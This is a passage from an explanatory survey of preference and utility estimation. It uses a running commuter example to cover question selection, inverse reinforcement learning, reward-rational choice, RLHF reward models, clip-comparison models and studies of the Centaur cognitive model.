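The simplest rule for choosing questions is to find the outcome with the widest range of possible utilities and ask a question that cuts that range in half. Hines restates a result that Craig Boutilier and colleagues proved for this rule, that with ten outcomes, 50 questions guarantee a recommended decision at most 0.05 worse than the best one on the scale from 0 to 1. But 50 questions are a lot, and many of them may not affect the decision.

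Choosing a better question depends on what the answer will be used for. Suppose an assistant knows only that the commuter's time is worth between $10 and $40 an hour, and it has to book either the train or the car, which is 10 minutes faster and costs $5 more. At $40 an hour, the 10 minutes are worth $6.67, so booking the train would lose the commuter $1.67. At $10 an hour, they are worth $1.67, so booking the car would lose $3.33. These losses are called regret. An assistant that minimises worst-case regret would book the train, and its worst-case regret of $1.67 is called the minimax regret.

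Now suppose the assistant can ask one yes-or-no question. If every value between $10 and $40 is equally likely, the most informative question is whether an hour is worth more than $25, since the answer halves the range. After a "yes", the assistant should book the car, but the car could still be the worse option by up to 83 cents. Asking whether an hour is worth more than $30 yields slightly less information (0.92 bits instead of 1, because "no" is twice as likely as "yes"), but either answer removes all the regret, because the better option changes at exactly $30. The $25 question makes more sense if the assistant will use the estimate for many different trips, and the $30 question if it has only this trip to book.

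Finding the best question is much harder when there are many outcomes and decisions, and Hines describes several shortcuts. One is to compare the recommended decision with its strongest rival, and ask about an outcome whose utility is uncertain and whose probability differs a lot between the two. Another is to calculate the minimax regret after each possible answer, and choose the question whose less helpful answer lowers it most. This method can stall, because sometimes every question has an answer that would leave the minimax regret unchanged. Averaging over the possible answers avoids this problem but requires an estimate of how likely each answer is.

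Hines also reports that minimax regret can be up to ten times the actual regret, so waiting for it to fall means asking more questions than necessary. Hines instead uses previous users' answers to estimate how much regret is likely. Another problem is that standard gambles assume people weigh outcomes by their stated probabilities, while psychologists have strong evidence that people distort probabilities. Hines designed a replacement set of questions that tolerates this distortion.

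A robot often asks a person which of two movements they prefer, choosing the pair for which the answer should reveal most about the person's reward function. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, noticed that choosing questions this way can go wrong when the robot has already learned from demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may steer it carefully around a laptop but give little thought to how close it passes to people. The robot then starts with a misleading estimate of how much the person cares about distance to people, and wastes its early questions correcting it.

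The method keeps the estimate for the features that the person taught well and discards it for the features they taught badly. It also pushes the weights of irrelevant features, such as distance to an apple on the table, towards zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the most informative questions are about them. In simulations covering 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the method earned 13% more reward than the standard approach after five questions and 11% more after ten.

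Merker and colleagues then tested the method on 12 people. Sometimes the robot also told participants which feature it was unsure about and asked them to focus on it. Both the method and the explanations significantly improved the estimates, and the explanations made the questions easier to answer. However, the researchers told participants what the robot's goals should be and told the robot which feature the teaching had neglected. The experiment therefore measured how well the robot recovered an assigned goal when it already knew what the teaching had missed, which is easier than discovering what someone wants.

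In simulations with one neglected feature, the explanations helped for the first few questions, but then the estimates got worse. Someone who considers only the distance from people reveals nothing about how to trade it off against keeping the cup upright. One participant worried about this trade-off and wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature over the others.

### Choices that contradict each other

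Some answers will conflict whatever the questions are. *Nonparametric estimation of utility functions* (2018) cites behavioural research suggesting that people tend to construct their preferences while answering, so an analyst shouldn't expect every answer to fit one fixed function. The paper separates uncertainty about outcomes that the analyst hasn't asked about from uncertainty that comes from the person. The estimated function should pass exactly through the answers if the person is perfectly consistent, but forcing it through inconsistent answers would treat every inconsistency as a real preference.

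An estimator that has to make every choice optimal can sometimes do so only by giving every option the same utility, which is useless because it makes any choice as good as any other. Nielsen and Jensen (2004), in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, warned that existing algorithms could produce such trivial functions. They instead treated inconsistent choices as random deviations from a true utility function. One of their two algorithms processes all the choices together, while the other adapts as new choices arrive, which suits people whose preferences change. In their experiments, both moved towards the true function even with very few observations.

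That is encouraging if the deviations are random, since random errors tend to cancel out. The error from a habit of driving every Friday does not cancel out, and observing more Fridays only increases confidence in the wrong estimate. LessWrong's *utility extraction* describes a proposal by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm that might help. They think people choose inconsistently because simpler processes in the brain, such as habit, overrule deliberate ones. If neuroscientists could predict when this happens, an estimator could give less weight to choices made from habit. This assumes that deliberate choices, rather than habitual ones, show what the person wants.

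Sometimes the contradictions form a loop, as when the commuter picks the train over the car, the car over the bus and the bus over the train. In an informal experiment, a researcher used the logit rule to train a small neural network on comparisons between items in a ranked list. When 10% of the choices were random, the network still recovered the right order. The researcher then made part of the ranking circular. The network approximated the overall order reasonably well and placed the items around the loop close together.

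We can see why by fitting the commuter's loop with maximum likelihood, which gives all three options equal utilities. With equal utilities, each of the three choices has a probability of one half, so the probability of the record is 12.5%. If the train is instead one unit above the car and the car one unit above the bus, two of the choices become more likely but the third becomes much less likely, and the probability of the record falls to about 6%.

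But a commuter who doesn't care how they travel and flips a coin each morning would get the same tied estimate as one who has firm reasons for all three choices. Another method is to reverse as few choices as possible until the loop is gone. This preserves more of what the person expressed, but here reversing any one of the three choices would remove the loop, so the result is arbitrary. The calculation can also take impractically long for large sets of options. An assistant that can talk to the commuter could show them the loop and ask which choice they would change.

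PEARL (Preference Extraction and Reward Learning), an algorithm from 2025, estimates utility from purchases by combining revealed preference theory with inverse reinforcement learning. Afriat's construction works only when the purchases are perfectly consistent. With PEARL, the analyst instead picks a form for the utility function, and the algorithm searches for the function of that form that comes closest to explaining the purchases. The form can be a neural network restricted to concave functions, which is flexible enough to capture how the price of coffee affects demand for pastries. The restriction probably loses little explanatory power, since by Afriat's theorem a concave function can explain any consistent list of purchases. PEARL outperformed the benchmark method on synthetic data, with and without noise. Real shoppers' purchases may be harder to explain, since their mistakes may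 not look like random noise.

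## How is utility estimated from sequences of actions?

People often take an action for what it leads to. Suppose the commuter walks home from the station each evening. The main road takes 20 minutes. The other exit leads into a grimy underpass, and from its far end the commuter can take back streets, which makes the whole walk 25 minutes, or cross a park, which makes it 30. Most evenings the commuter takes the underpass and then crosses the park. The whole walk suggests that they like the park, but an analyst who looked only at the turn into the underpass would think that they like underpasses.

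The detour also gives a minimum value for crossing the park. If the commuter's time is worth $20 an hour, the ten extra minutes cost $3.33, so crossing the park must be worth at least that much to them. This inference works only if the analyst knows where each turn leads and assumes that the commuter knew it too, so an estimator for sequences has to model planning.

### Markov decision processes

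The usual model of planning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (here, places on the map), a set of actions (turns), a probability for each state that an action might lead to, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the person got there.

The value of an action, usually written Q, includes everything that follows from it:

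Q(state, action) = reward now + discount factor × average value of the next state

The value of a state is the Q of the best action available there. We can ignore discounting on a short walk. Suppose each minute of walking lowers the commuter's utility by 0.1 and crossing the park raises it by 1.5. The total utility is then −2.0 for the main road, −2.5 for the back streets and −3.0 + 1.5 = −1.5 for the park route, so the commuter should enter the underpass.

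Now suppose the park gate is locked one evening in five, and the commuter finds out only on reaching it. Entering the underpass is then worth 0.8 × −1.5 + 0.2 × −2.5 = −1.7, which still beats the main road. If the gate is locked more than half the time, the main road is better. Someone who loves the park might then never go near it, so an analyst who didn't know about the gate would get their preferences wrong.

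Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour and a model of the environment. Usually many reward functions fit the behaviour, and IRL methods differ mainly in how they choose among them.

### Maximum-margin methods

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell looked for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

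Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version for learning a task from an expert. Their main example was driving, which they could do competently without being able to say how much weight they gave to following distance, speed or staying in the middle lane. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features like these. The expert tries to maximise it but need not succeed. The algorithm works as follows:

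1. Total each feature over a demonstration, with later amounts discounted, and average over the demonstrations. For a commuter who always crosses the park, the totals are 30 minutes of walking and one park visit.
2. Pick any policy to start with, such as always taking the main road, and total its features in the same way.
3. Find the weights, within a size limit, that put the expert ahead of every policy found so far by the largest margin.
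4. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the list.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the margin is negligible.

A policy with the same feature totals as the expert earns the same reward, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds, and that some random mixture of the policies it has found does almost as well as the expert. The number of demonstrations that guarantees this depends on the number of features, not the number of states, which helps when the map is large.

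The algorithm therefore returns a good policy, but its weights can be badly wrong, as Abbeel and Ng warn. Compared with the main road, the commuter's route has ten more minutes of walking and one more park visit. If we count each of these as one unit, the largest margin comes from giving both the same positive weight, as if the commuter enjoyed the extra walking. With those weights the park route is the best of the three, so the algorithm stops with the right route. But an assistant that used the weights to plan walks in another city would choose the longest ones.

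Margins also work poorly when people are inconsistent. If the commuter crosses the park on half the evenings and takes the main road on the others, their average reward lies between the rewards of the two routes, so no weights can give this behaviour a higher reward than both routes.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with inconsistency by applying the logit rule to whole paths:

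P(path) = exp(total reward of the path) ÷ the sum of exp(total reward) over all paths

Ziebart and colleagues derived the logit form from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over paths would reproduce the person's average feature totals. They chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, because any other would favour some paths without a basis in the features. That distribution has the logit form, and its weights are also the maximum-likelihood weights.

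Suppose the commuter crosses the park on half the evenings, and each minute of walking still lowers utility by 0.1. If we guess that the park is worth 1, the formula predicts that the commuter will cross it 38% of the time, which is too low. A guess of 2 gives 63%, which is too high. A value of about 1.5, equivalent to 15 minutes of walking or $5, gives the observed 50%. With many features, the algorithm adjusts all the weights together, each in proportion to the gap between the observed and predicted totals for its feature.

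A real road network has too many paths to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentials of the utilities of all the routes onward from each junction. It then works forwards to calculate how often the person is expected to use each road.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described the map's more than 300,000 road segments with 22 features, such as road type, speed and kind of turn. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

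| Method | Average share of the route predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Logit rule at each turn | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The differences are statistically significant but modest. Assuming that drivers want to save time already predicts most of the route. The test also provides little evidence about personalisation, since the researchers fitted one set of weights to all 25 drivers.

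The 2008 method handles random outcomes only approximately. Rawat and Rust explain that it can make people seem more fond of risk than they are, because it counts randomness in the outcomes along with randomness in the choices. Ziebart and colleagues fixed this in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the choices.

### Bayesian IRL

Maximum-entropy IRL produces a single set of weights. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir instead estimated a probability distribution over reward functions. They assumed that the person follows the logit rule at each step, with each action's Q in place of its utility.

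Suppose we start by thinking the park is equally likely to be worth 0, 1 or 2 to the commuter, and then see them cross it once. With β at 1, the probability of that walk is 14% if the park is worth 0, 31% if it is worth 1 and 60% if it is worth 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the park is worth 2 rises from 33% to 57%. After five such evenings, it reaches 96%.

With more features, there are too many candidate reward functions to check one by one. Ramachandran and Amir used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the candidates that spends more time on the more probable ones. This is slow because each new candidate requires solving a new planning problem. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) also found that the results depended heavily on where the walk started, and that the method improved only slightly on its initial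 guess. Their own version estimates β along with the rewards, so it can allow for a person who acts inconsistently. In their experiments, it produced policies that served the observed agent's preferences better than the agent's own behaviour did.

Ziebart and colleagues point out that when the logit rule is applied turn by turn, a path can lose probability just because it branches. Suppose the park is worth 1, so that the main road and the park route are both worth −2.0. At the station, the main road and the underpass look equally good, so the commuter takes each half the time. But after entering the underpass, the commuter still has to choose between the park and the back streets. The rule therefore predicts the main road on 50% of evenings and the park on only 31%. Ziebart and colleagues' formula gives both routes 38%.

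The Bayesian view also makes the older methods' assumptions explicit. According to Rawat and Rust, Ng and Russell's maximum-margin method is equivalent to picking the most probable reward function, given a prior belief that most rewards are close to zero.

### Dynamic discrete choice

John Rust's 1987 dynamic discrete choice model had already combined optimal planning with the hidden random influences that economists use to explain the logit rule. New influences arise at each step, so the commuter knows at the station that something may make the back streets more attractive by the time they get through the underpass. Having both routes to choose from at that point is therefore worth more than having only the one that is better on average.

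If these influences follow a Gumbel distribution, the value of having both routes is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of their values. With the park worth 1, this is log(exp(−2.5) + exp(−2.0)), or about −1.53. The main road is worth less, at −2.0, so the commuter enters the underpass 62% of the time. They then choose the park 62% of the time, so they choose it 38% of the time overall, exactly as in maximum-entropy IRL. Rawat and Rust show that the two models are nearly identical in general.

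Economists use such models to predict what would happen under conditions nobody has seen yet. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied too little to show what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues that estimated Danish drivers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated alternatives. It found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could raise more revenue, cut carbon emissions and leave most people better off.

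Much of the work in economics has aimed to reduce the computation. Rust's original method solves the whole planning problem again for every set of weights it tries. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to avoid this by estimating from the data how often people take each action in each state, and using those frequencies to predict what people will do later. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, most of the computation then has to be done only once. The resulting estimates are somewhat less precise, because the frequencies are uncertain.

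Machine-learning researchers have concentrated on problems that are too large for either method. In adversarial IRL, one neural network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the machine's, while the machine learns to make its behaviour indistinguishable from the expert's. The method needs only examples of what follows each action, not an explicit map. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment with a simulated four-legged ant that shows why the choice of reward matters. An earlier adversarial method trained the ant to walk but failed completely when the researchers disabled two of its legs. Adversarial IRL tries to separate the reward for a movement from the value of where the movement leads. Using the reward learned this way, the ant developed a new crawl. The proof that the separation works assumes that outcomes are predictable and that the reward depends only on the state, conditions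 that economic problems rarely meet.

In a 2026 study of serialised fiction, Lee and colleagues had to separate readers' enjoyment of the current episode from their anticipation of the next, because readers may pay for a dull episode in order to reach a better one. To do this, they borrowed an assumption from economics and fixed the value of giving up the series at zero, which gave all the other values a reference point.

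### Corrections, instructions and the off switch

In the methods above, the person acts while someone watches. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the same reasoning to other things people do around a robot. It treats each one as a choice from a set of options, and links each option to something the robot could do. It assumes that the person picks an option by the logit rule, where an option's utility is the reward for the robot behaviour linked to it.

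| What the person does | What they could have done | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two movements | Picked either one | The movement itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Made any possible movement | The movement itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Pushed it in any other way | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Left it on | Stopping there, or finishing the planned path |
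| Gives an instruction | Given any other instruction | All the paths that obey it, with equal probability |

Suppose finishing the planned path is worth either 2 or −2 to the person, and stopping is worth 0. With β at 1, they would switch the robot off 12% of the time if the path is worth 2 and 88% of the time if it is worth −2. If they switch it off, the odds that the path is worth −2 rather than 2 therefore rise about sevenfold. The robot can use this to avoid similar paths in future.

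The set of options affects how much a choice reveals. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a goal without crossing a rug. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, their answer may show that they want the robot to stay off the rug, but not whether they want it to reach the goal. If they demonstrate the better path instead, they also choose it over paths that end elsewhere, which shows that they care about the goal too.

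Guessing the options wrongly is therefore risky, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge. If the commuter has never heard of the back streets, taking the main road does not show that they prefer it. Likewise, someone may switch a robot off for a reason unrelated to its path, such as a ringing phone.

Because every kind of behaviour now has the same type of formula, a robot can combine evidence from different kinds by multiplying their probabilities, provided they are independent of each other given the reward. It can also calculate which kind of feedback would be most informative. In the environments Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were best at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. The kind of feedback a person chooses can also be evidence. For example, someone who switches the robot off when they could have nudged its arm probably thinks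 a nudge would not have been enough.

### People who are still finding out what they like

All these methods assume that people already know what they want, even if they pursue it imperfectly. But someone new to a film service may watch a few documentaries and comedies before discovering that they like thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) examines what an observer can infer about such a learner. The learner finds out how rewarding each choice was, but the observer sees only the choices.

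They first assumed only that the learner's average regret shrinks to zero over time. Average regret is the reward lost per choice compared with always choosing the best option. Under this assumption, the observer can do well by simply guessing that the learner's latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 more than the learner's own total regret. When the best choice depends on the situation, the observer applies the rule to each situation separately, and the extra loss is at most the number of situations.

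But the observer may learn nothing about the other options. Suppose the viewer only ever watches thrillers. They have no regret whether they enjoy only thrillers or enjoy every genre equally. Both cases produce the same record, so no method can be right about both, however long the record is. A service that knows only the viewer's favourite genre cannot tell what to recommend once they have seen every thriller it has.

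The results are better for a learner who follows the logit rule using their current estimates of the rewards, if those estimates converge to the true ones. The observer can then estimate the differences in reward from how often the learner chooses each option. If 60% of the films chosen are thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% documentaries, then with β at 1 the estimated reward for thrillers is 0.69 higher than for comedies (the natural logarithm of 60/30) and 1.79 higher than for documentaries (the natural logarithm of 60/10).

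The early experiments distort these percentages less as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a bound on the error in the estimated rewards. One part of the bound accounts for chance variation in the choices, and the other for the learner's mistakes about what they like. If the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero. The bound applies only once the learner has tried every option, and it is loose when they choose some options very rarely.

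The observer also has to know β. If the observer assumes it is 1 and it is really 2, all the estimated gaps are twice as large as they should be. The result also depends on the learner still choosing worse options sometimes, even after learning exactly how good they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that this is not a realistic account of human limitations, since a perfect logit chooser would have to know every reward precisely. A viewer who settles on thrillers and watches nothing else would stop providing the evidence the method needs.

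## How do reward models and language models estimate preferences?

Most of the methods described so far need an analyst to list the features that matter, such as minutes, dollars and visits to the park. This is hard to do for a chatbot's answers. People can usually tell which of two answers is better, but nobody has a formula that calculates this from things a computer can count. Developers therefore use people's comparisons to train a neural network that scores answers.

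### Training a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure for collecting preferences. Developers collect prompts, generate at least two answers to each, and ask people which answer is better. Comparing answers takes much less work than writing an ideal one. In one real example, someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer.

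The reward model usually starts out as a language model. Developers remove its final layer, which predicts the next word, and add one that gives a single number, the score r. They then adjust the network to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z))

Suppose the person preferred the Ramaphosa answer, but the network at first scores it −0.1 and the Zuma answer 0.4. The preferred answer is 0.5 behind, so the network assigns a probability of 38% to the person's choice, and the loss is 0.97. Training pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other's down. When the preferred answer is 1 ahead, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. When it is 3 ahead, the probability is 95% and the loss is 0.05. The strength of the push is one minus the probability, so it falls from 0.62 to 0.05,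 and training concentrates on the pairs that the network still gets wrong. Each adjustment also changes the scores of other answers, which is how the network learns to score answers that nobody has compared.

This is a random utility model. The function σ is the logit rule for two options, and minimising the loss is the same as maximising the likelihood. It differs from the commuter's model only in using a neural network instead of a weighted sum of minutes and dollars. If developers freeze the network and train only the last layer, the model is again a logistic regression, but with thousands of features learned by the network (4,096 for the language model LLaMA 7B).

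As with the commuter, the data determine only differences in utility. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt fits the data equally well, because people compare answers to the same prompt. If a poem scores 3 and some tax advice scores 2, the comparisons give no reason to think the poem answers its prompt better than the advice answers its own.

The developers then train a chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. They usually penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, since it could otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

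### What the scores mean when the logit rule fails

Suppose everyone thinks answer A is better than B and B is better than C, but 40% of their responses are coin flips because they are tired or in a hurry. Then A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each 80% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce all three rates under the logit rule, because the rule multiplies the odds. If A beats B by 4 to 1 and B beats C by 4 to 1, A should beat C by 16 to 1, or 94% of the time.

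Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training in such cases moves towards the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. If some set of scores fits every pair exactly, training will find it, given enough data and a flexible enough network; otherwise, the resulting scores are a compromise between the pairs.

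In the example, if people compare all three pairs equally often, the best compromise puts A 0.97 above B, and B 0.97 above C. It predicts that A beats B 73% of the time and C 87% of the time. If the developers instead ask about A and C ten times as often as about the other pairs, both gaps shrink to 0.73, even though the people and their preferences are the same. The ranking stays the same, but the sizes of the gaps depend partly on how often the developers ask about each pair.

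More data doesn't eliminate the error that arises when the logit rule fails. In simulations by Pukdee and colleagues with about 131,000 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the rule held and 6.6 when it didn't. They designed the two cases so that the scores converged on the same values, so nobody could have detected the problem from the scores alone.

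They also proved that the rule fits if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected answers come from independent sources, such as one good generator and one bad one. They are more doubtful about datasets in which someone edited the rejected answer to produce the preferred one.

The choice of comparisons also affects how well the scores carry over to new material. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, then tested them on one of the four, UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions. The model trained on UltraFeedback agreed with the test labels 82% of the time, while two trained on safety-related comparisons agreed 74% and 75% of the time. The test labels came from another reward model, so these figures measure agreement between estimators rather than with people.

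### Comparing clips of behaviour

For robots and game-playing agents, people often compare short clips of behaviour. The usual assumption is that they tend to prefer the clip with the larger total reward:

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(sum of rewards in clip 1 − sum of rewards in clip 2)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, think this is wrong. They imagine a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall that ends just before the impact, and another in which a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains no damage, so its total reward is higher, but most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, which here means the value lost compared with the best possible behaviour from the same starting point:

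P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

regret of a clip = value of its first state − (sum of its rewards + value of its last state)

As before, the value of a state assumes the best actions from there on. The formula for regret applies when each action has only one possible outcome. When chance is involved, regret is instead the sum of how much worse each action was than the best one available, so a bad bet adds to regret even if it wins.

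The two models make different predictions about the commuter's walk home. Each minute costs 0.1 and the park is worth 1.5, so the best walk from the station totals −1.5. One clip shows the first five minutes along the main road, and the other shows five minutes in the underpass, ending at its far side. Each clip has a total reward of −0.5, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. But the rest of the walk is worth −1.0 from the far side of the underpass and −1.5 from the main road. The underpass clip therefore has no regret and the main-road clip has 0.5, so the regret model predicts that the commuter will choose the underpass clip 62% of the time. If we fitted the summed-reward model to choices made at that rate, we would wrongly infer that the commuter likes underpasses.

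Knox and colleagues also asked what unlimited comparisons would reveal if people followed one of these models exactly. They call a model identifiable if the comparisons always lead to a reward function with the same optimal behaviour as the true one. They proved that the regret model is identifiable. Only optimal clips have zero regret, so people following the model favour them over all other clips, and together the optimal clips show which actions are optimal in every state.

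In general, the summed-reward model isn't identifiable from comparisons. Suppose a safe action earns nothing, while a risky one wins 11 or loses 10 with even odds. The risk is worth taking, but wouldn't be if the prize were 9. Someone who compares the outcomes without error will rank winning first, safety second and losing last in both cases, so their answers can't show which action is better. Random errors would help here, because their frequency depends on the differences in reward between outcomes, but they don't help in every case. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 points to every step leaves the difference in reward between any two clips of equal length unchanged, so comparing those clips can't reveal the change. But the robot now gains a point per step and does best by never reaching the goal.

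Knox and colleagues created a game about a delivery van on a grid to test which model describes real people better. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep costs $50, and each move costs a little. They taught people the game and its payoffs, then showed each person 40 to 50 pairs of clips to compare. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model fit these best, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to people's actual answers was about 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively.

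The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. The regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few preferences to learn from, but both models did well with many. Since the participants had learned the payoffs beforehand, the experiment shows how people express a goal they have been given, which may differ from how they express goals of their own.

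The regret model also assumes that people know what will follow each clip. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes that people instead add the rewards in the clip to their own estimate of what comes next. If the commuter wrongly believes that the park gate is locked, they expect the rest of the walk after the underpass to be worth −2.0, and will choose the main-road clip 62% of the time. An estimator that allows for mistaken beliefs can attribute this choice to the commuter's belief about the gate rather than to a dislike of the park.

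Developers can also try to make people's answers fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that training people beforehand, or changing the wording of the question, can move their answers towards either regret or summed reward. This should make the estimates more accurate, but it also means the same person can give different answers about the same two clips depending on how the question is worded.

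For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two models make the same predictions. The two answers being compared start from the same prompt and nothing follows them, so the difference in regret is just the difference in reward. The distinction matters for systems that act over many steps.

### Interviews and predictions from text

Language models can also estimate preferences without a separate scoring network. There are three main ways to do this, and they differ from reward models in what they produce:

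| Method | What people supply | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Comparisons | A score for any answer or clip |
| Interview by a language model | Answers in ordinary language | A text describing the person's preferences |
| Prediction from text | A description of the person, or a record of earlier choices | A predicted choice, or a probability for each option |
| Fine-tuning on recorded choices | Many choices, usually from many people | A probability for each option |

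In an interview, the language model chooses each question based on the earlier answers. It might ask the commuter why they sometimes drive, learn that they hate standing on the train, and ask whether they would stand for a shorter trip. It could then write: "Prefers the train if a seat is likely. Will pay a few dollars more to avoid standing when tired." The analyst didn't have to think of seats in advance. In experiments that Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023, interviews like this were often more informative than instructions people wrote themselves, and people found that they took less effort.

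The resulting text includes some of the person's reasons, but it doesn't show whether a likely seat is worth ten extra minutes. Ranking two particular trips requires interpreting the text. Another language model usually does this, and two models may interpret the same text differently. The method also relies on people describing themselves accurately.

A language model can instead predict a choice directly from a description of the person, such as their age, job and opinions. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) note in *Cross-Centaur* that such descriptions can be incomplete and that the predictions can depend on the wording of the prompt. Ordinary chatbots may also be the wrong models to use. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares language models with people across a large collection of behavioural experiments. It finds that post-training, which turns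 a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, consistently makes a model's behaviour less like people's. A plausible reason is that training a model to give good answers makes it worse at predicting the mistakes people make.

### Centaur

Fine-tuning on recorded choices is more direct, since it trains the model to predict what people do. The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions, what each participant saw and what they chose. The experiments cover about 60,000 people and more than 10 million choices, many of them between gambles or between slot machines with unknown payouts. Binz and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on this text. The loss was again the negative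 log of the probability the model gave to the person's choice.

They tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had left out of training, and on experiments that differed from those in the training data. The table gives the average loss, where lower is better. The specialised models are psychologists' models for each kind of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised model |
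|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

These losses mean that Centaur gave new participants' actual choices a typical probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur predicted choices better in all but one of the experiments that had a specialised model for comparison.

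The comparison favours Centaur somewhat, because each specialised model used one set of parameters for everyone, whereas Centaur could see a participant's earlier choices and adapt to them. Researchers normally fit the specialised models to each person separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*.

### Does Centaur use shortcuts?

Models can also use earlier choices as a shortcut. If someone tends to repeat their last choice, a model can often predict the next one without using any information about the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat specialised models even without this information. In other tasks, it did worse than the specialised models once the researchers removed the earlier choices.

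Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it does best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always output the letter J. When they left only the sequence of choices, it won on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

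The test with the letter J is weak evidence for this. The prompt still included the participant's earlier choices, and if some of those were not J, a good predictor should expect the participant to keep ignoring the instruction. Every change Liu and Ding made also made Centaur's predictions worse, so Centaur was using some of what they removed. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, thought four tasks could not refute the general approach but did shift the burden of proof.

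A broader test came in August 2026, when Oh and Gobet published *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026). They trained smaller models on Centaur's data and removed information from the prompts of 27 experiments, a step at a time. They measured the results on a scale where 1 is the performance with the full prompt and 0 is guessing:

- Without the instructions, the models scored 0.84.
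- When vague phrases such as "some points" also replaced the details of what participants saw and won, they scored −0.12.
- With little more than the sequence of choices, they scored −0.26.

The models depend heavily on the content of the experiments. Oh and Gobet found that Xie and Zhu's result holds for the two tasks that both studies used, but not on average. However, the models may have done worse than guessing on the stripped-down prompts because they had never seen such prompts in training. A model trained only on sequences of choices might do better, so their poor performance doesn't show that the sequences contain no useful information.

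Oh and Gobet also found that models with about a hundredth of Centaur's parameters can match it on new participants. Larger models were clearly better on 18 experiments of kinds absent from the training data, so size seems to matter mainly for new situations.

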